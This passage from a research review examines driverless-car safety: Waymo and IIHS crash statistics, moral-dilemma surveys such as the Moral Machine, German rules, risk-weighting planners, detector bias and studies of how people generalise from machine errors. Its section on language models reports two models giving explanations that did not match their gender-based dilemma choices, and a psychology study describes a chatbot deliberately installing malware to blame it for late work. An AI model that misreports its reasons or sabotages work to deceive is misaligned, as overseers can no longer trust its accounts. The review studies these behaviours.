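An obvious worry is that Waymo counts its own crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a separate count by IIHS. Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and found that only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

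City by city, the two analyses agree much less.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes | IIHS: crashes people would report |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

Austin is easy to explain because Waymo had barely started there by 2024, but San Francisco is harder. The two columns cover different crashes in different years, and the human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Most of San Francisco's better result therefore comes from its higher human benchmark.

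*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that after Waymo's San Francisco service opened commercially, its cars drove in areas where the expected human crash rate was over 30% higher than the county's. Even if IIHS made no allowance for this, a 30% correction would move its figure only from −35% to −50%. A single city's percentage is too uncertain to quote with much confidence.

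IIHS's analysis was also not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code such reports and compared the results with the structured data that companies file alongside them. In 26 crashes, the damage pattern showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model coded only seven of them that way from the company's account. Of the crashes for which a company had named a police agency in the data, 46% had narratives that never mentioned one and that the model classified as not worth reporting. Human readers may do better, but an outsider who relies on these narratives will probably undercount such crashes.

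### Objections to the benchmark

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without it, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%.

Empty cars matter about as much. A taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In one sample, someone was injured in 14% of crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with people aboard. If all of Waymo's crashes had been as harmful as those with people aboard, its injury rate would be around 1.04 and its advantage 72%. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount. This suggests that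 empty cars explain only a modest part of the gap.

Applying both adjustments gives an advantage of about 59%. This estimate is deliberately conservative, since people do leave some injury crashes unreported.

The available data don't support the claim by other critics, whom Infobae quotes without naming, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo says emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a more direct test, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims against Waymo were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the newest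 cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

Waymo's cars also drive only on city streets that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Matching the benchmark by area removes much of the bias this could cause, because the human drivers in the comparison use the same streets. But the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and the five cities get too little snow for the results to cover driving in it. The results support a claim about these cities, but not about a city like Denver in January.

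A subtler complaint is that driverless cars may cause crashes by braking unexpectedly, and then be counted as the victim. In Denver on 27 August 2026, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Westword reported that both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said its car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

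Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit each other, the opposite of what we would expect if odd braking were a large problem. They also found that Waymo's cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do. Jang used no mileage data and instead compared how often driverless cars strike and are struck in the more serious rear-end crashes. Human drivers do each equally often, while driverless cars struck about 0.12 times for every time they were struck. Teoh's figures imply a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60, or 0.15. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that Jang's kind of method suits driverless cars, but the two methods give nearly the same answer.

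### Other companies

All of this evidence concerns Waymo. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Amazon's Zoox that human drivers would have reported, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with the robotaxi service Tesla has run in Austin since 2025. A crash rate for Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving can't resolve it, because that rate would measure the software and its human supervisor together.

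Some older evidence suggests that companies differ. California regulators did collect mileage during the early driverless trials in San Francisco, and Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The sample was small, with well under a million miles for Cruise. Still, the finding is a reason to judge each company separately, rather than credit self-driving cars in general with Waymo's record or condemn Waymo for Cruise's crash.

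### Which human is the yardstick

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on "careful and competent" human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or texting. The two standards could differ widely, since about 30% of US road deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

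Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, but a rough estimate is possible. If the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and one driver is to blame for each crash, 44% of the vehicles in crashes are driven by people who did nothing wrong. A person who never caused a crash, but was only average at avoiding other people's mistakes, would therefore be in a crash 44% as often as the average driver.

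Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the average by its own figures, about 28% after the adjustment for empty cars, and 41% without the correction for unreported crashes as well. Even at 41%, its cars do about as well as this blameless driver. The estimate for that driver is crude, because injury crashes may involve a different mix of vehicles and a careful driver also avoids some crashes that others would have caused. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that Waymo looks good only when compared with drunk drivers.

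Injury rates barely reflect some of what a careful and competent driver does, such as stopping for a school bus. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin without hurting anyone. A fleet can therefore have a low injury rate and still fall short of the British standard in a particular situation.

### Who gets the benefit

An average can also improve while one group does worse. In this invented example, a fleet and a set of human drivers cover the same distance.

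| People injured | Human drivers | Invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 800 | 200 |
| Pedestrians | 150 | 60 |
| Cyclists | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 |

The fleet cuts injuries by 65%, and cyclists suffer 80% more of them. A planner could produce this result if its designers gave a lot of weight to staying clear of oncoming cars and little to leaving room for bicycles. (Whether designers may ever make such a trade is an ethical question, which the rate can't settle.)

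Waymo's figures show no such pattern for the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these groups are broad, and the overall figures could hide an increase in a smaller one, such as wheelchair users. If wheelchair users accounted for 1% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had, or about ten, and Waymo's cars had twice that many, the overall reduction would be about 80% instead of 82%. Nobody would notice the increase unless that group's figures were published separately.

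### Averages and rare decisions

Crash rates are good evidence about a car's routine judgements, such as how fast to approach a crosswalk or how closely to follow another car. An earlier analysis, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that better perception and freedom from drowsiness or drink would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, designers would have to program the cars to put safety first. Waymo's reductions are about twice that size or more, which suggests that its cars drive more cautiously than people as well as seeing more. Many of these judgements involve ethical choices, and on average the cars seem to make them in ways that hurt fewer people.

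The same rates are weak evidence about unusual situations. If some kind of hard case comes up once in a million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 271 times by June 2026. Even if they had handled every one correctly, the formula used above for deaths allows a true failure rate of up to 3 ÷ 271, or about one in 90. A careful human might fail one time in a thousand, and we couldn't tell from the data whether the cars fail at that rate or at one in 90. The mileage total also combines every version of the software since the driverless service began, so the current version may have met the hard case only a few dozen times.

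Crash rates also exclude bad decisions that don't lead to a collision. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. That makes the comparison fair, but it would also exclude a crash in which a Waymo car blocks a lane and causes another driver to hit a cyclist. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that safety dashboards can work as public relations that play down edge cases.

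In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Judging by that record, a fault serious enough to stop the service had not shown up in the Phoenix crash rate.

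## Surveys and tests of ethically loaded driving choices

Hard ethical choices are too rare in traffic for crash rates to show how a car handles them, so researchers have asked millions of people whom a car should hit and tested planning software and language models on similar choices. The surveys are evidence about what people want from cars. None of the tests used a car in service, so their results apply only to experimental software, mostly in simulation.

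### The trolley problem on the road

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a paper about abortion. The driver of a runaway tram will kill five people working on the track unless he steers onto another, where he will kill one. Most people think he should steer. Foot compared this with killing one person to use his body to save several others. Nearly everyone thinks that is wrong, and the puzzle is to explain why the two cases differ when the numbers are much the same.

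In the driving versions, a car can't stop in time. It may have to hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, or either pedestrians or a wall, which would kill its passenger. Replacing the tram driver with software changes two things. The possible victim may be the person who bought the car, and engineers make the choice in advance, so nobody can excuse it as a split-second mistake.

### A good car for other people to buy

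*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People answered differently when the researchers asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of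 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when people considered what they would buy.

This is a social dilemma, in which everyone wants others to cooperate but is tempted not to. Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, such as by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. But people disliked that solution here. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate the software and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths.

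Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to safer cars. Suppose driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year in some country, and a rule for dilemmas would save five more. A two-day delay in introducing the cars would cancel a whole year of the rule's benefit.

That argument depends on the rule putting buyers off, and the evidence for this is thin. The respondents had just pictured their car killing them, and hardly any of them can have ridden in a driverless one. The researchers warn that these attitudes may not last. The market has also changed since 2015. Most driverless cars that carry the public today are taxis, and the operator chooses their software, not the passenger. The operator has to consider regulators and injured pedestrians as well as its passengers.

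People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) put 184 people into virtual reality as passengers, pedestrians or onlookers. Those who saw the scene as pedestrians preferred the car to endanger its occupants, but they did not favour themselves when the alternative victims were other pedestrians. In this experiment and a second one with simple animations, people judged human drivers and self-driving cars much alike, though their preference for minimising harm was somewhat stronger for self-driving cars.

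### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched the largest survey of this kind, an online game, in June 2016 and described it in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Each dilemma showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which the software picked from about 26 million possibilities. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

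The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- crossing legally or illegally
- swerving or staying on course

The software mixed these factors at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately, as a difference in probability. Young characters, for example, had a 0.49 higher probability of being spared than old ones. This means that in a straight choice between a young group and an old one, the young were spared about three times in four.

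The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed when respondents were grouped by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion.

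The strength of these preferences varied by country. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in more unequal countries more strongly favoured high-status characters.

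The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. The format also gave visitors who thought a car should ignore age no way to say so, because they still had to choose who would die. If half of all visitors always spared the young and the other half tossed a coin, the site would record a difference of 0.50, almost exactly what it found. The result could therefore reflect either a widespread mild preference for the young or a split between people who care about age and people who think it irrelevant, and those two populations would want different laws.

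### Real cars don't know whom they will hit

The main objection to these surveys is that no car ever faces such a choice. A real car has only probabilities, and it can't tell a doctor from a criminal. In the Moral Machine, the identity of every character and the outcome of every choice were certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

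Defenders of the surveys answer that the dilemmas represent conflicts that appear only in statistics. Kallioinen and colleagues attribute this reply to Bonnefon and co-authors and give the example of cars that reduce total casualties but leave more pedestrians among the victims.

Suppose a fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year. If its cars stay one metre from the cyclist, four cyclists and one car occupant die. If they stay a metre and a half away, which puts them closer to oncoming traffic, one cyclist and three occupants die. The chance of a death on any single pass is at most five in a billion, too small for the pass to seem like a dilemma. But whoever sets the distance is choosing between five deaths and four, and deciding whether most of the dead are cyclists or occupants. Uber's engineers made this kind of trade-off when they limited how hard the Tempe car could brake.

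The reply shows that the trade-offs are real, but it is less effective as a defense of the surveys. Someone who would kill one person for certain to save five may think differently about moving a tiny risk from one large group to another, and the surveys didn't test that choice. Most of the nine factors, such as social status and fitness, also have no counterpart in a setting such as passing distance. The closest match is the choice between passengers and pedestrians. This is the question engineers most need answered, but the preference was one of the weakest in the experiment, so its 40 million decisions give them little guidance.

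### What German rules allow

Germany has gone furthest in writing official rules for these choices. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published rules for automated driving. The seventh puts human life above the lives of animals, which matches the preference of Moral Machine respondents. The eighth opposes any standard procedure for dilemmas. The ninth strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bars people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing those who do not. For example, a car could not swerve into someone on the pavement to save its passenger.

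The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Most people in the surveys would allow it.

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas and wrote part of the ninth rule into law. The Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to one person or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

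This conflicts with the public's preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow public opinion, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car kills children in a dilemma. However, the law only forbids treating a child's life as worth more than an adult's when the car must hit one of them, so a car may still slow down outside a school because children run into the road without looking. Such a car uses age to predict what people will do, and nearly all the protection software can offer children comes from making such predictions and controlling the car's speed.

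The eighth rule is harder to follow than the ninth. Engineers can decline to write a procedure for choosing victims, but whatever the software does instead, such as braking in a straight line, becomes its standard response.

### Weighing each person's risk

A planner can handle both routine driving and dilemmas if it calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, as Google's patent does. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that does this calculation separately for everyone near the car.

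The Munich planner generates many possible paths several times a second or more, and for each path it estimates the chance of hitting each road user. It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt. The main ingredient is how abruptly the collision would change that person's speed. For a collision between A and B, with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is

m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

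When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second (22 mph), the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5. A curve fitted to US crash records converts the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the chance of serious injury. People outside a vehicle have a separate curve because they have nothing around them to absorb the impact.

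The researchers deliberately left out age and gender. This fits German law but makes the injury estimates less accurate, because an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 20-year-old in the same collision. A planner that predicted injuries as accurately as possible would therefore steer further away from old people, the opposite of what Moral Machine visitors wanted.

Once each person has a risk score, the planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It ranks the remaining paths by a weighted sum that includes risk, comfort and progress. Four principles determine how risk counts in that sum. The first favours a low average risk, and the second favours small differences in risk between people. The third is based on the worst possible injury, however unlikely. The fourth gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger,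 for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

These principles can pull against each other. The invented example below uses only the first two, with risks in thousandths.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 1 | 2.5 |
| Risk to a cyclist | 5 | 2.5 |
| Risk to a pedestrian | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average risk | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average difference between two people | 3.3 | 0 |
| Sum, with equal weights | 5.3 | 2.5 |

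The planner would choose Path B, which has 25% more total risk than Path A, unless its designers gave equality less than about 15% of the weight they gave average risk. Path B also endangers a pedestrian who would be safe on Path A, which is hard to reconcile with the German rule about uninvolved people. One can defend B by arguing that nobody should carry five times the risk of the person in the car. But "fair distribution of risk" doesn't determine which path to choose, because both are fair by some reasonable standard.

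The responsibility principle is the most contentious of the four. It would have given less weight to the woman in Tempe because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The researchers argue that it discourages people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They never let it reduce a person's weight to zero, and they admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

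The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. It ran each planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, the ethical planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger. Both planners that considered risk kept everyone safer than the standard planner did.

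The total harm from simulated collisions to road users outside the car was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. There were few collisions, so this may be chance. Still, the ethical planner's main success was in lowering its own estimates of risk. The test also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

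Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner assesses every danger from its own car's perspective. If a car overtakes another through its blind spot and cuts in ahead, the manoeuvre may be safe according to the overtaking car's data on both positions, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and may swerve. Their own planner therefore estimates how well others can predict its car's movements. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily anticipate the move and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. The researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it barely exist.

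The study also tested a purely altruistic setting, in which the car ignored the risk to its own occupants. This setting had the worst total of the three. It put the occupants in considerable danger, and other people were not consistently much safer than with a planner that counted everyone's risk. Always sacrificing the occupants is therefore a poor model of ethical driving, even by the standard of minimising harm.

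### People the software doesn't see

All of these planners assume that the car has detected everyone nearby. A person the software misses has no risk score, so the planner counts no harm to her on any path. If the software misses some groups more often than others, the car will protect them less, even though nobody has given their lives a lower weight.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that experimental detectors trained on street images were somewhat less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues later tested eight experimental pedestrian detectors and found the clearest gap by age, with the detectors missing children considerably more often than adults. The evidence about children is stronger, and their smaller size partly explains the gap. A child 1.2 metres tall who is 20 metres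 away takes up as much height in a camera image as a 1.8-metre adult who is 30 metres away. If height in the image were all that mattered, the car would detect the child 10 metres later than the adult, which at 25 mph means 0.9 seconds less warning.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of adults and 20% of children at a certain distance, and the planner gives equal weight to everyone it detects. At that distance, children would go unprotected twice as often as adults. The car would be more dangerous to children even though its designers had obeyed the German ban on weighing lives by age.

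These tests used research software on camera images, often one frame at a time. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's track people over many frames and also carry lidar and radar, which don't depend on skin colour in the same way, so the gaps may be much smaller. To find out, an outsider would need the companies' detection records, sorted by age and skin tone.

### Language models and learned ethics

Researchers also give driving dilemmas to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models don't control any of the cars described so far, so the results provide little evidence about driving. They are more useful for judging whether a machine's stated principles predict its choices.

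Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on seven sets of questions, one of them built from the Moral Machine. A model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then had to guess how the first would answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation describes how the first model decides, it should improve the guess. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

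(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if seeing the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%. Explanations helped with every model overall. They helped most with questions about diabetes, where the average score was 42.8%, and least with the Moral Machine, where it was 6.0%.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Both models spared the women each time, which matches the public's mild preference in the Moral Machine and would break the German rule, although the only principle cited in the explanation would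 be legal.

This was a single dilemma, chosen because it was striking, and models sometimes answer the same question differently by chance. Across all seven sets, Mayne and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of these two models' explanations misled every model that used them. They saw no general pattern of hiding social bias. But the low score on driving dilemmas is an average over thousands of answers, which is a good reason for an inspector to test what a system does when the victims change places rather than rely on its account of itself. The score also limits what one can learn from *Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025), in which an older OpenAI model reasoned through the dilemmas of an imaginary driverless bus. The model's reasoning impressed Brophy, but he didn't measure whether its reasons matched its choices.

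In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University tried to teach ethics to driving software. They built a program that takes over when braking can't prevent a crash and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and labelled each with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Then they trained the program with human feedback, in which people compare two behaviours and the software learns to produce the kind they prefer.

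The program trained with human feedback picked the least harmful action in 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with 90.3% without that feedback. The team concludes that people reward heroism and self-sacrifice over counting casualties, and that the program faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The feedback came from two students, as the team acknowledges. The program's errors also look more like a training fault than a moral outlook. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50% and beaten the trained one. The trained program never swerved left, though it did swerve right. Someone who dislikes redirecting harm, or who admires self-sacrifice, has no obvious reason to prefer one side of the road. The team also reports that the part of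 the program that learned from the students had fitted noise in their answers.

The 90.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because that version of the program received its reward from the designers' own scoring and didn't have to learn what people value. Neither test used a car or driving simulator. The program received each scenario as a list of 40 numbers.

### Whether to cross a double yellow line

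Everyday manoeuvres get much less research than dilemmas, although cars perform them constantly. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. The researchers showed them a video of a self-driving car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The passenger had a meeting to get to. The opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it.

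The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. Many of the experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because its makers would have programmed it to obey the law, or expected an impatient human to take over and pass. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. Of these, only the one specialist in law said it should stay behind. The others thought it should pass, pointing out that a car close behind can make a cyclist anxious and that a queue of frustrated drivers creates its own dangers. One said that a car that had to avoid all risk would never move.

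The experts consistently put safety first and accepted that a car may break traffic law for a good enough reason. But one expert who favoured passing also said that cars should not copy local drivers who habitually ignore the rules at roundabouts.

The interviewees were a small group of insiders, and the interviewers didn't directly ask them what the car should do, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence of what the public would want. The public might be stricter, or might agree at first and change its mind after a head-on crash. Still, the interviews concern a choice a car could face every day, and they reveal a disagreement that the Moral Machine couldn't, between people who want a car to obey the rule and people who want it to serve the rule's purpose.

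The experts' answers share one weakness with the Moral Machine: the experts were told that the opposite lane was empty, whereas a car has to detect that for itself. Designers who let a car cross a double yellow line for good reasons must also decide how certain it has to be that nothing is coming, and none of the reasons the experts gave determines that threshold.

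## How people generalise from a machine's error

Few people who hear about the Tempe crash or the school buses in Austin look at the software logs or the crash rates. They learn that a machine did something terrible and form a view of that machine, of others like it, and perhaps of software that has nothing to do with cars. Psychologists and economists have tested how people generalise in this way. Their experiments measure how much people trust machines rather than whether the machines deserve it, so they can show that people reach a conclusion too readily, but not that the conclusion is false.

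### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people develop it from watching the model make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They received details of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. First, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the results, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each close forecast.

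In four studies, people who had seen a model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Two of these studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, involved ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. In another, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. A fifth study, of 206 people, showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied only the payment. The model did better than people in every study, and on the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

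Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Those who had seen both the model's performance and their own expected it to get about 16 right, which was still far too high. They expected to get about nine right themselves, so on average they still thought the model was better, but they were less willing to rely on it. The effect was modest. Among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

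Someone who expects driverless cars never to crash will likewise lose confidence at the first crash, even if the cars crash far less often than human drivers do. But the participants in these experiments were betting a few dollars on forecasts, and they were judging the same model they had watched. The experiments don't show whether its mistakes would have made them less willing to use a different model.

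### From one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people, a tendency called algorithmic transference. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

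In the first study, 205 people read a news story, adapted from a real one, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. These are the average ratings from that study and four others.

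| Decision | People | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security (sample representative of the US) | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud (people with a background in technology) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Aid to poor families (parents and pregnant women) | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 |

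The gap is consistent but modest. If we picked one person at random from each half of one of the first three studies, the person who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. No effect would be 50%. In the last study in the table, the figure is about 67%.

Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In the study of 502 people, participants also rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing this work around the country were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. Participants who did well on a quiz about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly.

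A further study of 403 participants tested the explanation more directly by telling some of them that states hire different contractors, so the states' algorithms have very little in common. Participants who were not told this gave ratings of 5.28 for algorithms and 4.39 for people. Among those who were told, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. A general dislike of algorithms should have produced a clear gap in both groups, so the result supports the researchers' explanation.

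The main weakness is that none of these studies had a group that rated algorithms without first reading about a failure. The gap may therefore combine what people inferred from the failure with what they already thought. In some studies everyone learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but that figure doesn't give separate error rates for algorithms and people. The studies also concern government offices, and people might generalise differently from a car's failure.

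The most troubling finding for driverless cars is that people generalise less from an algorithm's error when a person will make the final decision. In a study of 304 people, the average rating was 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone, 4.60 for a second person, and 4.30 for a second algorithm that would only assist a person. The participants had no evidence that this person would catch any mistakes. A human overseer can miss a mistake, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, or make one, as Waymo's remote assistant did. A company could therefore regain the public's trust by announcing that a human is in charge, without making its system any safer.

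### From one AI's misconduct to all AIs

*Algorithmic Transference* is about incompetence. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) looks at wrongdoing and describes moral spillover, in which people's moral judgement of one individual spreads to others in its group.

Their first experiment, with 720 people, described an assistant, either a person or a chatbot, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so that it could blame the damage for its late tasks. In a comparison version, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. This comparison, which the transference studies lacked, shows what people think when nobody has misbehaved. People who read about the misconduct considered the assistant and others of the same kind more likely to act immorally, less likely to act well and less deserving of moral concern. This spillover to other assistants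 was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and 684 people answered questions about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". The misconduct still made people think worse of AIs but no longer made them think worse of humans. Participants judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, so harsher judgement of the individual can't explain why they thought worse of AIs in general.

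Manoli and colleagues call it a double standard that people generalise more readily from one AI's misconduct than from one person's, but this can be read more charitably. People have met thousands of other people, so one dishonest colleague adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity. Most know much less about AI systems, so a single story should change their view more. It still shouldn't change their view of AI in general by much, because that category includes everything from chatbots to surgical robots.

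*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four more experiments in which people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. It attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier work similarly rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes.

The belief that machines don't learn can't be the whole explanation, though. It gives people a reason to expect the same machine to repeat its error, but they have reason to suspect a different machine only if they also assume that the two are alike or that neither can learn. The belief is also only partly true of driverless cars. A Waymo car doesn't learn from being ticketed, but when engineers changed the software after the school bus violations, the whole fleet received the change. Violations in Austin then became less frequent,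 though they didn't stop.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also generalise from one of a machine's abilities to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

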